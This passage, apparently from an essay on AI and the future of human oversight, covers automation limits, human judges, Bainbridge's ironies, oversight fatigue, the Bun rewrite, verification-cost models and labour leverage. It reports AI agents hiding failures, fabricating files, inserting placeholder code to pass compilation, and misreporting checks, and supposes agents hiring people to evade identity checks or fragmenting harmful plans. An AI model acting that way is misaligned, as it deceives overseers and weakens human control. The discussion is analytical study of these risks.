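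Narayanan would apparently still object to handing over control. He asks his audience to imagine AI systems that own companies and hire and fire people, and calls this dystopian because of what it would do to human dignity and democratic government. He holds this view even if the AI is aligned, meaning it pursues what people want. He says preventing this outcome will take policy and politics, which relies less on the market than the 2025 essay did. Making AI more reliable would not answer his objection.

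### Susskind's three limits

The economist Daniel Susskind looks for reasons people would still have work alongside artificial general intelligence, which he defines as machines that do every economically useful task more productively than people. He finds three limits to automation and a weakness in each.

The **general equilibrium limit** comes from comparative advantage, once prices and wages have adjusted across the economy. Suppose a machine can write 100 contracts or cook 10 meals in an hour, while a person can write one contract or cook five meals. The machine is better at both, but it gives up ten contracts for each meal it cooks, while the person gives up only a fifth of a contract, so it is more efficient for the person to cook. Susskind points out that this does not determine the wage, and in some of his own models wages fall to zero as people crowd into a shrinking set of tasks.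 People are also left with whichever tasks the machines' time is too valuable for, and these need not include supervision.

The **preference limit** applies where customers want a person to do something. Chess is more popular than ever, although no human can beat the best programs, and a dying patient may want someone who feels their suffering rather than merely recognising it. But tastes change, and some people may come to prefer the machine's work. Few would keep insisting on a human no matter how much better the machine became.

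The **moral limit** applies to tasks that people believe a human ought to do, whatever customers prefer. Common examples are firing a weapon, sentencing an offender and making a life-or-death medical decision. Susskind finds several reasons for this belief. Some people follow Kant in thinking that only rational creatures can exercise moral judgment, so a machine could at best copy it. Others hold that only a person can be responsible for the result, or that there is a solidarity between the judge and the judged.

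Of the three limits, only the moral one deliberately reserves something like oversight for people. Susskind adds that with general AI, the moral task becomes the much larger one of giving the system feedback so that its conduct across many areas fits human values. Most researchers assume that people should do this too. He notes that OpenAI's 2022 plan was an exception, because its final stage was to train AI systems to do alignment research.

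### What a human judge adds

The most detailed case for a moral limit concerns judges. Tasioulas (2024), in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, considers whether AI should replace them in applying the law to an established set of facts. He picks the ground most favourable to machines, which is consistency. In one study of American asylum cases, allocated to judges at random, one judge admitted 5% of applicants and another 88%. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that an algorithm would give the same answer on Monday as on Wednesday. (Sunstein's point holds for a fixed formula. The agents in the Princeton tests often gave different answers to the same question.)

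Another legal scholar, Eugene Volokh, would accept an AI judge if its opinions were as persuasive to a panel of expert lawyers as those of human judges. Tasioulas objects that the rule of law requires more than decisions that happen to match the law, because its purpose is to respect people as beings who can weigh reasons and act on them. He thinks a human judge can do three things for the person before the court that a machine cannot do, or at least cannot do as fully.

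One is to explain the decision. An explanation of how a machine reached its answer may not exist, or may be too technical for the litigant to follow. It may also be the wrong kind of explanation. Researchers found that a program for telling wolves from huskies relied on snow in the picture. Lex Machina, a system that predicts the outcome of American patent cases, uses facts such as the names of the judges and law firms. That may work well, but it isn't applying patent law. A machine could write a proper legal justification afterwards, but Tasioulas calls this "fool's gold" if the real cause of the decision was something else.

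A judge can also answer for the decision. She commits herself to following the law and to her ruling as the correct way to apply it, and the losing party can hold her to that. Supporters of AI judges reply that somebody always answers for designing and adopting the system. Tasioulas calls this point vitally important, but he thinks answering to everyone for a system differs from answering to one person for what happened in their case. He cites the psychologist Mandeep Dhami, who reports that offenders she worked with preferred a human judge even knowing the human might make more errors.

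Finally, Tasioulas appeals to what he calls reciprocity, his developed version of the solidarity that Susskind mentions. Citizens use their reason to follow the law, and a judge uses hers to apply it to them. At a trial each side hears the other's reasons. He draws a comparison with the two kinds of doctor in Plato's *Laws*. The doctor who treats slaves prescribes by trial and error, explains nothing and hurries off to the next patient. The doctor who treats free citizens questions them, teaches them what he can, and prescribes nothing until they agree.

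Real judges often resemble the slave doctor, because their reasoning can be opaque and their written reasons may be rationalisations. Tasioulas replies that human judging could at least do better, which gives people something to hope for. That is a fair reason to keep the institution and try to improve it, but it does little for a litigant whose judge did not listen.

### How long the moral limit would last

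Susskind has a test for whether a moral limit on automation would still hold if machines became much better. If the argument for keeping a person gives any weight to results, then at some level of performance the machine's results will outweigh everything else. The limit holds however well machines perform only if the argument rests entirely on how the decision is made.

Arguments based on what AI cannot do are the most vulnerable to advances in AI. Paar (2026) defends human judges on the ground that AI lacks the social skills for fact-finding, the legal skills for assessing facts and the ability to give reasoned justifications. Paar considers these failings qualitative and insurmountable. The argument depends on that prediction, and Susskind observes that experts have a poor record of identifying permanent limits on what machines can do.

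He is also sceptical of arguments from explanation, since machines might eventually give reasons that are easier to follow than a human's. A doctor pressed to explain a diagnosis often appeals to instinct. Tasioulas demands that the stated reasons be the real cause of the decision. This is harder to satisfy, though he allows that older AI systems built from explicit rules might partly meet the demand.

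Answerability and reciprocity are stronger grounds for keeping judgment with people. In *The Algorithm and the Tribunal*, Meliniotis (2026) argues similarly about whether English law should enforce a fully autonomous AI's rulings in construction disputes. The paper sets aside current technical weakness and treats adjudication as "a human practice of responsible judgment", and greater accuracy wouldn't make a machine a party to that practice.

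But a job can disappear even if the value it served remains. Tasioulas leaves open how much answerability should weigh against better decisions, and expects the answer to vary with the kind of case. By Susskind's test, his overall position is therefore mixed, and sufficiently good machines could overturn it. An asylum seeker facing a lottery between a 5% and an 88% chance of success might reasonably give up a human hearing for a system that was reliably right.

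The argument for keeping the process human is weaker for doctors than for judges. Suppose that among 1,000 patients a machine would miss two cancers and a doctor ten. Keeping diagnosis human for the sake of the process would then leave eight more people with an undetected cancer, and very few patients would agree to be among them. On Tasioulas's view, whether a sentence is just depends partly on how the court arrived at it, whereas a diagnosis is right or wrong however it was reached. Doctors might keep the part of their role that Plato admired, which is explaining the options, finding out what the patient cares about and getting consent. That gives doctor and patient a say in the treatment, but it doesn't give the doctor much ability to check the diagnosis.

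Some people would insist on a human regardless of the results. Susskind thinks their view is consistent, but he expects that as machines improve, it will become clearer whether these people really care so little about outcomes.

### A person in the role who does not understand the case

The arguments that last longest survive improvements in machines because they don't depend on the human being good at the job. But for the same reason, a rule based on them could keep someone in place who no longer follows what happens there. A legal duty to have a human decide can ensure that a person is present much more easily than it can ensure that they understand what they are deciding.

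Courts may already show how this could work in practice. *Commentary on John Tasioulas* relays reports about a platform called Phoenix, which analyses a case and drafts a judgment that the judge "then reviews and signs". According to a *Global Times* report of April 2025, Phoenix had handled over 15,000 cases in China and raised efficiency by nearly 40%. These figures don't measure how long the judges spend on the drafts or how often they change them. The judges might read every page, but a judge who read none of the draft would also satisfy a rule requiring a human signature.

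Defenders of human judgment can reasonably reply that a judge who signs an unread draft fails by their own standard. Tasioulas values a decision that someone reaches by considering the law and the parties' arguments, and then stands behind. The signer has done none of this, and would also fail Sterz and colleagues' condition of epistemic access. To be truly answerable for a decision, then, a person has to understand it. Narayanan includes the same requirement in his picture of future work, where software engineers have to know the code well enough to be accountable for it.

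The reply establishes what the role would have to be, but not how anyone would keep it that way, given how much effort it takes to check a machine's work properly. Tasioulas worries that people who no longer decide real cases will lose the skill to do so, and with it the ability to criticise the machines. Narayanan describes a similar "dependence spiral" in his own research, in which he uses AI for a task he hasn't mastered and loses what little skill he had. He tries to learn a task before automating it, refuses to treat agents as black boxes, and spends about ten hours a week on new topics and ways of working. A professor can arrange his week like that, but a judge whose court installed drafting software to get through more cases probably can't, and neither can an approver whose queue grows whenever the agents speed up.

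## The argument that the remaining roles become nominal

The case against relying on the last human tasks for oversight is that working alongside capable machines tends to turn even conscientious overseers into something like a judge who signs drafts unread. The machines produce more than anyone has time to read, and the overseer comes to depend on the machines' own reports of what they did. Her skills fade without practice, and refusing brings her more trouble than approving. This can happen without anyone abolishing her job or planning to make it nominal. Experiments are needed to measure what share of errors real reviewers miss, but these mechanisms give reason to expect that share to grow.

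### Bainbridge's ironies

Much of this argument is decades older than AI agents. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes industrial plants and aircraft where automatic systems handled normal operation and a person stood by for emergencies. Designers who thought operators unreliable automated everything they could and left them the remaining tasks. These were usually monitoring the automatic system and taking over if it failed, and automation made people worse at both.

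An experienced operator can move a plant to a new setting with a few well-timed actions, while a novice overshoots and makes it swing back and forth. The skill fades with disuse, so an expert who has spent years watching a screen may have become a novice again. She will also have to take over when something has gone wrong and the plant needs unusual handling, and she will start without a feel for what it is doing. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get that feel, but someone answering an alarm has to act at once.

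Bainbridge also reported a concern that the automated systems of the time depended on skills their monitors had gained by running the plants manually. Their successors would not have that experience. Classroom teaching could not replace it, because people forget knowledge they don't use and may never have properly understood it.

Bainbridge cited research showing that even a highly motivated person cannot keep their attention on a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can replace the person, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Managers sometimes made operators keep a written log to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Requiring a signature on an approval form is probably no better at making people pay attention to what they approve.

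Even an attentive reviewer can't check each decision as it happens, because firms install computers to decide faster than people and take more into account. She can only ask whether the result looks acceptable. If the firm automated the decision because human judgment wasn't good enough, it is unclear why her judgment should prevail when she disagrees with the computer. Bainbridge called this kind of monitoring "an impossible task". It is more feasible when the reviewer can pause the process, and Bainbridge concluded that people who aren't under time pressure can be impressive problem solvers.

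Each remedy in the paper gives up some of the savings from automation. Operators could run the plant by hand for part of each shift or train on simulators. If they must monitor a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to work at a speed and by methods they can follow, even when this is less efficient. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, since their operators get the least practice. *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?* (Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues, 2012) used case studies from three domains to identify where the ironies persisted three decades later.

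### When the machine explains itself

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) extend the argument to AI agents and summarise it as "oversight degrades the overseer". Plant operators had only one role, but the person overseeing an agent is usually also its user and wants the task finished. The agent keeps interrupting her to ask for permission, and after enough requests she stops paying close attention to what she approves. To follow the agent properly, she would need to read its reasoning, tool choices, tool inputs, changes of plan and exchanges with other agents.

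Since she can't read all that, she reads the agent's summary. The summary can mislead her, as a faulty gauge could mislead a plant operator, but the agent can also write a persuasive explanation of what it reports. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents gave reasons that did not reflect what drove their actions, or hid failures by fabricating files or substituting one source for another. They also cite a study in which experienced programmers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do.

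Suppose the chilled-food firm's buying agent can't open a new supplier's hygiene certificate, relies on an expired one and reports that the supplier has passed. The approver would discover this only by opening the certificate herself, and nothing in the summary gives her a reason to. Mitchell and colleagues suggest comparing summaries with the raw log of actions, which would catch the problem provided the agent can't edit the log and somebody makes the comparison.

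Mitchell and colleagues also describe how poor review could make later review worse. Developers often train AI systems on human feedback, and may count a user's approval as a sign of success. If tired reviewers approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training on their approvals would produce more output like that. They call this a potential loop. They have evidence for parts of it, such as people preferring AI systems that flatter them, but not for the whole loop operating in a deployed agent.

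Their evidence also doesn't fully support their slogan. Much of the research they cite on fading skills concerns people who use AI to do a task, such as writing an essay, and some of the rest consists of programmers' reports of their own boredom. This research doesn't directly test people whose main job is to oversee AI. An inspector who still did the underlying work by hand one day a week might keep her skills, and Mitchell and colleagues recommend roughly that. Their worry applies best when the person using the AI is also the one overseeing it, as is now the case for most people who use agents.

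One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns something for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent asks her to authorise an action partway through a plan. They add that agents are changing faster than researchers can study their effects. That is a good reason not to count on people adapting, but it doesn't show that they will fail to.

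### Why approving is easier than refusing

A reviewer who has the time and skill to check requests still needs a reason to do it. Suppose one request in 200 is harmful and a careful check takes five minutes. The reviewer then spends nearly 17 hours checking for each harmful request she stops. Her manager sees the delay every day, but nobody sees the harm she prevents. The harm she lets through may surface months later in another department. If she refuses a request that turns out to be fine, the agent immediately stops, colleagues wait and she has to explain herself.

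Mitchell and colleagues warn against productivity targets that reward volume, and against giving the review to someone who benefits when the output passes. They want firms to reward good scrutiny and to separate the reviewer's role from the roles that benefit from approval. The reviewer's incentives also depend on whom the law blames after an accident, which could make her more careful or more defensive.

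Operators may be passive because management requires it. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual. This is only one anecdote, but those operators evidently wanted to run the plant, and management kept them watching it instead. If that is common, tiredness and boredom explain only part of why a role becomes nominal, and the way the firm designed the role explains the rest.

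A firm could test whether its approver's role had become nominal by planting known errors in her queue and seeing whether she catches them, which Mitchell and colleagues call using canaries. It could also watch for review times that fall while the approval rate stays the same, or have her record her own view before she sees the agent's. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that people game whatever a firm measures. For example, a reviewer expected to reject 5% of requests will find reasons to reject 5%.

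### Eleven days of code

The translation of Bun from one programming language, Zig, into another, Rust, illustrates the volume problem. Bun is a program for running and building JavaScript software, with more than 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. In May 2026 he had copies of Anthropic's AI model Claude do the translation, which took 11 days. He published his account, *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), that July, as an employee describing his employer's product.

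The original program had 535,496 lines of code, not counting comments. Spread over 11 days, that is about 48,700 lines a day. Assuming a careful reviewer reads 400 lines an hour, each day's code would take about 122 hours to read. Reading the translation would have taken longer, because it added more than a million lines.

| | Counting the original lines | Counting a million added lines |
|---|---|---|
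| Lines per day | 48,700 | 90,900 |
| Hours needed to read one day's lines | 122 | 227 |
| Reviewers needed, at eight hours a day | 15 | 28 |

A reviewer who read twice as fast would halve these figures. But the work also came in bursts, and at the peak the agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, so each minute's output would take more than three hours to read.

Still, people could have read all the code. A million lines at 400 an hour is 2,500 hours, so five people working 40-hour weeks would have finished in about three months. That is much longer than the 11 days the project took, but much shorter than the full year Sumner estimates a small team would have needed to rewrite Bun by hand. Reviewers can't keep up with the volume largely because people are no longer willing to wait for them.

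The usual reply is that tests and sampling can replace reading, and Sumner relied heavily on tests. Bun already had a test suite with a million assertions, which are automatic checks that the program does what it should. The tests were written in a third language, so they worked on the new version too. At least two other copies of Claude reviewed each change. They saw only the change, not the reasoning behind it, and were told to assume it was wrong. They caught real faults, including code that looked plausible and compiled but would have released the same memory twice.

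Sumner mostly directed and adjusted the process. He spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude, tried them on three of the 1,448 files, and then monitored the agents' output for most of the 11 days. When something went wrong, he changed the instructions instead of correcting the code by hand. When he wanted the code to compile, for example, the agents began replacing difficult functions with empty placeholders, which compile. He gave the reviewing agents a rule against long comments that excused workarounds, and the problem stopped within hours.

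Sumner's oversight was meaningful in at least some respects. He noticed that the agents were meeting the letter of his request but missing its purpose, and he had the power to change what they did. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that control doesn't require a person to approve every step. The resulting code also seems to work. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, has run on the Rust version since June, and Sumner reports that "barely anyone noticed". Willison (2026) found convincing evidence of the Rust version in his own copy of Claude Code, which confirms that Anthropic shipped it but not that it is sound.

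These checks left several gaps. Tests find only the faults someone thought to test for. Bun's developers had run the same test suite on the Zig version, with memory checks at every change and a tool that fed it unusual inputs around the clock, but many crashes and memory leaks still got through, so passing those tests again can't rule out similar faults. The Rust compiler rejects many such errors, but only in code that follows its safety rules, and Sumner left some of the exceptions to deal with later. Tests are also much better at confirming that a program does what it should than at ruling out unwanted behaviour. A hidden function that responds only to one secret input would pass them all. The tests also don't show whether the team understands the code it now has to maintain, although Sumner kept it close to the original partly to help with this.

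Sampling is a good way to discover an agent's habits, such as leaving placeholders, but a poor way to find a rare mistake or anything deliberately concealed. One reviewer would need about 25 hours to read a random 1% of a million lines. If the agents had made the same mistake in 300 places, she would have a 95% chance of reading at least one of them, but if they had made it only once, her chance would be 1%.

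A translation is also unusually easy to check, because the original shows what the new version should do. If the chilled-food firm's agents propose supplying a new town, the approver has no earlier version to compare the plan with and no way to test today whether it is a good idea.

### A race between two costs

Catalini and colleagues turn this difference between easy and hard checking into a model of the whole economy. In its simplest form, each task has two costs:

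- Cost to automate = i / K
- Cost to verify = w × t / S

The variable i measures how hard the task is to automate, from 0 to 1, and K is computing power combined with accumulated knowledge. The reviewer's wage is w, and t is the time before an outcome shows whether the work was good, which may be milliseconds for an error a compiler catches and years for a venture capital investment. S is the reviewer's experience, which lowers the cost of verification because an expert can often predict the outcome without waiting for it. A firm can profitably automate a task when the cost of automating it is below the wage. It can afford to verify the task when the cost of verification is below B, the most it will spend on checking.

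Computing capital (K) can grow very quickly because firms can keep buying computers, while human experience (S) grows slowly because people need years to acquire it. MIT Sloan describes the result as a race between a rapidly falling cost and a persistent plateau.

An invented example shows what happens as the costs diverge. Suppose machines can profitably do 40% of tasks. The results of a task take between zero and ten days to appear. These delays are spread evenly across that range and are unrelated to how hard the task is to automate. Firms can afford to check tasks whose results appear within five days. Then computing power doubles, and later the reviewers' experience halves.

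| | Profitable to automate | Affordable to verify | Both | Profitable to automate but not affordable to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 40% | 50% | 20% | 20% |
| After computing power doubles | 80% | 50% | 40% | 40% |
| After experience halves | 80% | 25% | 20% | 60% |

Catalini and colleagues define the measurability gap as the first column minus the second. In the example, it rises from −10 points to 30 and then 55. They point out that the gap can be negative while some automated work still goes unchecked, as in the first row, so the last column is the better measure of danger.

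### Why firms deploy what they cannot check

Catalini and colleagues argue that a firm will often use work it can't verify, though nothing in the cost formulas requires it to, because it keeps the savings from automation while other people bear much of the harm. Suppose that checking a batch of orders would cost £100 and prevent £400 of expected harm. A firm that would bear all the harm would pay for the check. But if 90% of the harm would fall on customers and suppliers, checking would save the firm only £40, so it would skip the check.

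Firms could also have AI check AI, as Sumner did. Catalini and colleagues warn that the AI doing the work and the AI checking it may share blind spots, so that the measured amount of checking goes up while real errors get past both. Bun's reviewing agents did catch the writing agents' bugs, so a second copy of a model is useful. But nobody can count the errors that both copies missed, and Catalini and colleagues simply assume in their model that the penalty for shared blind spots is large.

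Meanwhile, experience declines for two reasons. Catalini and colleagues call the first the "Missing Junior Loop". People become experts by doing routine work near other experts, and firms automate routine work first. In the model, experience eventually settles at the time people spend on routine work and practice, divided by the rate at which experience fades. If routine work falls by half and no practice replaces it, experience falls by half too, as in the last row of the table. They cite a 2025 study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues that found a 16% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. This is consistent with juniors losing work, but doesn't show that anyone's ability to check has declined.

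The second reason is the "Codifier's Curse". Whenever an expert corrects an agent, the correction becomes training data, and a later agent can handle the case without her. The approver in the chilled-food firm would teach the agents with every careful rejection. Experts as a group might do better to withhold their knowledge, but each has a reason to sell it, since a rival who knows much the same will sell if she doesn't. This is in tension with the worry that reviewers approve without thinking, because an inattentive approver teaches the agents very little. Both could happen, with the best reviewers training their replacements while the others approve without thinking.

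### How far to trust the model

Catalini and colleagues haven't calibrated their theoretical model to data. The numbers in their graphs are illustrative, and the core version takes wages, checking budgets and the growth of computing power as given. The model therefore shows how these pressures could reinforce one another, but not how strong they are or how soon they would matter. The claim that the gap is "structurally destined to widen" is stronger than the model supports, since better tools could make results visible sooner and reduce the cost of checking.

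Some conclusions also come directly from the assumptions. The model includes a measure of alignment that settles at T / (T + ηG), where T is the time people spend on oversight, G is the measurability gap (when positive) and η is how readily systems drift from what people want. With η at 1 and a gap of 0.4, raising T from 0.1 to 0.5 increases alignment from 0.20 to 0.56, while with no oversight alignment falls to zero. But the equation assumes the drift, and if developers could build systems with an η close to zero, neglect would do little damage.

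Another difficulty arises in an extension where Catalini and colleagues let wages rise faster than experience, so that the best reviewers are the most expensive per task checked. That seems plausible, but taken literally, the formula then makes checking cheaper as experience disappears, while the argument about juniors depends on checking becoming more expensive.

### The Hollow and Augmented Economies

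Catalini and colleagues describe two possible outcomes. In one, the **Hollow Economy**, measured output grows explosively while people lose control of what it is for. More and more work satisfies the available metrics without giving people what they wanted. Their examples include a tutoring system that raises students' satisfaction by handing them the answers, and code that passes every test but contains a serious hidden weakness. Because the damage shows up late, the economy looks healthy until several failures arrive together. People might still hold every role that involves approving or signing off on work, but those roles would be nominal.

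In the Augmented Economy, people's capacity to check AI systems grows along with the systems' capabilities. Firms use tools that condense an agent's behaviour into signals an expert can follow, and juniors gain experience in simulations instead of routine jobs. Systems default to cautious behaviour when oversight weakens, and firms pay for more of the harm they cause, so they have a reason to spend more on checking. The main lesson, according to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 447*, is that human control will depend on people putting their effort into monitoring and verification.

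Catalini and colleagues argue that the training in this plan has a limit. A simulation can teach only what people already know, and if it can reproduce a task perfectly, a machine can learn that task too. The human reviewers would therefore need to be good at exactly the cases that are hardest to practise.

They expect good reviewers to be scarce and unevenly spread, even with more investment in checking. Firms will hire experts where failure is expensive for the firm itself, as in healthcare, finance and defence, and the best experts may work for a few companies rich enough to insure the results. Where the harm falls on other people, as when the chilled-food firm's agents overcharge a town with only one shop, the person approving the agents' decisions might do little more than click a button.

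## Whether being needed gives people control

The chilled-food firm can't run for long without its technician. Suppose he has noticed that its AI agents charge more in towns with only one shop, and he wants that to end. His best way to pressure the firm is to threaten to stop work.

### What a threat to stop work can buy

Suppose each day without refrigeration costs the firm £5,000, and a replacement technician would take four days to arrive and cost an extra £3,000. If the current technician walks out, the firm loses £23,000, so that is roughly the most it would give up to keep him, whether in pay or other concessions. If he demands that the firm stop overcharging customers, and overcharging earns it £200,000, it will let him go. If he asks only that customers get a week's notice of price rises, and this costs £5,000, it will probably agree.

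Someone with a veto over how much the firm produces can gain some say over what it does, as long as giving in costs the firm no more than managing without that person. The technician has to choose between influence and pay, because both come out of the same £23,000. He can also bargain only over things he knows about. The agents make thousands of decisions he never hears of, and if the firm promised to lower its prices, he couldn't confirm that it had done so without access to its records.

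The harder a technician is to replace, the more he can demand. If nobody else could repair the equipment, he might be able to insist that the firm stop overcharging altogether, so in an extreme case scarcity can give a worker control. But the firm can anticipate this, which gives it a strong reason to train a second technician or sign a contract with a repair company before he makes any demands.

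### People hired by software

Software already directs a lot of physical work. A ride-hailing app typically offers each trip to a driver, sets the fare, tracks the route and collects the passenger's rating. Researchers call this arrangement algorithmic management. The company can't move passengers without drivers, but when one driver declines a trip, the app usually offers it to another nearby. Drivers can turn down trips, but they have no say in how the app assigns or prices them.

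Unlike those apps, where the customer is a person, RentAHuman lets AI agents do the hiring. The software engineer Alexander Liteplo and his co-founder Patricia Tani launched it in February 2026. An agent can search for people by location, skills and availability, send one of them instructions, check photos or video of the finished job and release the payment. Financial Express' *Beyond the bot* lists collecting parcels, attending meetings, inspecting property and setting up hardware among the tasks, at rates from $1 to around $100.

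Early on, RentAHuman's site showed more than 160,000 people signed up and 81 AI agents posting jobs, or about 2,000 people for each agent. Within two weeks of its launch, the site reported 539,000 registered workers, according to *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026), and it now advertises more than 787,000 profiles. These are the company's own figures, and a profile isn't necessarily an active worker. Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) describes a reporter who earned nothing in that time.

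The service may not last. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* calls it "probably just a gimmick", and one early listing offered $100 to hold a sign reading "An AI paid me to hold this sign". Its founders disagree, and in their profile at the startup investor Y Combinator they predict that AI will create demand for more human work. Even if they are right, more demand wouldn't give each worker much leverage while so many others are waiting. An agent without a robot needs a person to collect a parcel, but almost anyone willing to do it will suffice.

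These workers may also know very little about what their work is for. Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* mentions a listing that paid $30 an hour to count pigeons in Washington. The person counting doesn't need to know who wants the number, or why. The purpose is obvious in other jobs, such as delivering beer to a convention after the agent helping to run it detected that supplies were low.

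An agent could also divide a plan so that no worker sees enough of it to object. The chilled-food firm's agents might pay one person to count the lorries leaving a rival's depot, another to photograph its prices and a third to ask shopkeepers when their contracts end. Each errand is harmless by itself, but together they could serve a plan to drive the rival out of a town and then raise prices there. Some of the three workers might have refused to help if they had known about the plan.

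In some cases, letting AI agents hire people could weaken human control. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* compares RentAHuman to services that pay people to solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep bots out. RentAHuman's tasks include signing documents where a digital signature won't do and collecting packages that require identification. These requirements put an identifiable person into a process, and an agent can now meet them by hiring someone. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues more generally that an agent able to hire people gains all their physical abilities, from driving a car to meeting someone face to face.

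### How coal miners helped to win the vote

Workers have sometimes turned a choke point into lasting power, and coal is probably the best example. In *Carbon democracy*, the political theorist Timothy Mitchell (2009) traces how coal gave workers this power. Coal came from relatively few places and reached factories, ports and cities along narrow railway and canal routes, so workers at the main junctions could cut off an industrial region's energy. From 1881 to 1905, American coal miners went on strike about three times as often as the average for major industries. Strikes also tended to spread from the mines to the railways and docks.

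Miners worked with unusual independence. A pair typically had their own section of the seam and decided where to cut and how much to leave standing to hold up the roof. They understood the work, and managers could not easily watch them do it. Mitchell thinks much of their militancy came from defending this independence against mechanisation, longer hours and lower pay.

Governments and owners took the threat of strikes seriously. Strikes in Germany in 1889 shocked Kaiser Wilhelm II into abandoning Bismarck's hard line and supporting labour reforms. In 1914 a massacre of striking miners at Ludlow, Colorado, caused a political crisis for the Rockefeller family, who owned the mines. They hired a Canadian labour expert, Mackenzie King, to find a new way to manage workers. King warned that stopping the mines and railways could paralyse a nation more effectively than a wartime blockade. He later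 became prime minister of Canada and the architect of its welfare state.

Mitchell concludes that the danger helped push industrialists and their political allies into accepting welfare programmes and universal suffrage, which they expected to weaken working-class mobilisation. The miners' power to stop production thus helped them and other workers win votes, which gave them some influence over governments, but the miners won no say over who burned their coal or what for.

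How much of this was due to coal is open to dispute. Smith-Nonini and Nonini (2014), in *Fueling the neoliberal turn*, object that Mitchell neglects other ways in which labour shaped democracy, including the "sewer socialism" of American local politics in the early twentieth century and the European labour movements of the late 1940s. Mitchell himself denies that a fuel determines a country's politics, and says workers had to build connections and alliances. Workers could threaten to cut off the coal supply, but they still needed unions and parties to turn that threat into rights.

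The choke point didn't last. After the Second World War, American planners set out to move Western Europe from coal to oil, partly to undermine the miners, and diverted steel and Marshall Plan money to a pipeline across the Middle East. Producing the same amount of energy from oil took fewer workers, and they worked above ground, where managers could supervise them. Mitchell compares the coal network to a tree with a single trunk and the oil network to an electrical grid with many possible paths. If workers at one site went on strike, companies could send tankers elsewhere.

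Workers still found weak points in the oil supply. In 1948 Iraqi oil workers shut down K3, a pumping station that supplied fuel to other stations on the pipeline, and posted guards to stop any fuel from leaving. After two weeks, the company surrounded them with machine guns and armoured cars and cut off their food. The strikers set out to march 250 kilometres to Baghdad, but police trapped them at Fallujah and the strike leaders went to prison.

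### The controllers Reagan dismissed

American air traffic controllers seemed to be in an even stronger position in 1981. They guided 14,000 commercial flights and 800,000 passengers a day, and only trained people could do the work. On 3 August, nearly 13,000 of the 17,500 members of their union, PATCO, walked out. The strike was illegal because they were federal employees. President Reagan gave them 48 hours to return. About 1,650 did, and he dismissed the other 11,350.

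During the strike, the country still needed air traffic control, but for a while it could manage with far fewer controllers. Butterworth, Schultz and Schultz, in *More Than a Labor Dispute*, describe how the Federal Aviation Administration kept aircraft flying with about 3,000 supervisors, 2,000 controllers who had not joined the strike and 900 from the military. If all of them worked the 60-hour weeks that the strikers complained of, they supplied about half the hours that 17,500 people would have worked at 40 hours a week. Airlines at major airports also halved their peak-hour schedules, and before long about 80% of flights were operating as planned.

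PATCO had organised slowdowns and mass sick leave since 1968, and each action had given the government and airlines a reason to reduce the controllers' leverage. According to ABA Journal's *August 5, 1981*, officials and airlines had drawn up detailed plans for a strike long before it came. Within four weeks, the agency's training school had over 45,000 applications.

The union had counted on all its members joining the strike, but not all of them did, according to UTA Libraries' *The 1981 PATCO Strike*. It also had few allies. Most airline pilots opposed the strike, and they watched more carefully for other aircraft to make up for the missing controllers. The public mostly heard about a demand for an extra $10,000 a year, although the largest group of the union's 97 demands concerned working conditions, from staffing to dress codes. The controllers wanted some say over how they worked, but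 they lost their jobs, and the union lost its legal right to represent anyone.

Less than five years after the dismissals, the new controllers had begun to organise over similar complaints about long hours, old equipment and dictatorial managers, and they voted overwhelmingly for a union.

### What made the difference

These cases differ in how easily others could do the work, how well the workers coordinated, how much they understood and what protected them when they refused.

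| | Could others keep things going? | Did the workers act together? | Did they understand the process? | What protected them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal miners, 1880s to 1920s | Not easily, until oil replaced coal | Often, along with rail and dock workers | Yes | Their numbers and allies |
| Iraqi oil workers, 1948 | Not for two weeks | Yes, but at a remote site | Yes | Nothing that could stop armed force |
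| Air traffic controllers, 1981 | Yes, at about 80% of flights | Mostly, but with few allies | Yes | Nothing, since the strike was illegal |
| RentAHuman workers, 2026 | Yes, from a very large pool | No sign of it | Often only their own errand | The site mentioned no insurance or worker protection |

Three historical cases can't prove a general rule, but they show that neither understanding a process nor holding a choke point is enough to give people control. The controllers understood their process thoroughly, and the workers at K3 held a choke point.

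Workers' power depends largely on how hard they are to replace, but that isn't only a matter of skill. Harley Shaiken, a labour expert whom Butterworth and colleagues quote, points out that American janitors have gone on strike and won, although their work takes much less training than an air traffic controller's. He credits their alliances with other workers and the community, which made them harder to replace. Reagan's plan worked because thousands of supervisors, soldiers and pilots cooperated. If the pilots had refused to fly without the usual controllers, the strike might have ended differently.

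Machines could remove that kind of protection. A neighbour may decline to take a striking technician's job, but an AI system that can run the repair robot will do the job unless someone has built it to refuse. Software can also create routes around a person whom the work once had to pass through. If the chilled-food firm's approver keeps rejecting the agents' orders, and the firm pays reviewers in several cities, it can send the orders to a reviewer more likely to approve them. To stop the orders, she would need the other reviewers to refuse too, and she may not know who they are.

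### Soldiers and officials who can refuse

Refusal matters most when the order is to help someone seize or abuse power. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) observe in *AI-Enabled Coups* that even dictators need soldiers, civil servants and a working population. These people can disobey, and a leader must consider that before giving an order. Their examples include company whistleblowers, soldiers who refused to join coups, and the "Saturday Night Massacre" of 1973, when the US attorney general and his deputy left office rather than carry out President Nixon's order to dismiss the prosecutor investigating him. The next official in line dismissed the prosecutor, but the scandal badly damaged Nixon.

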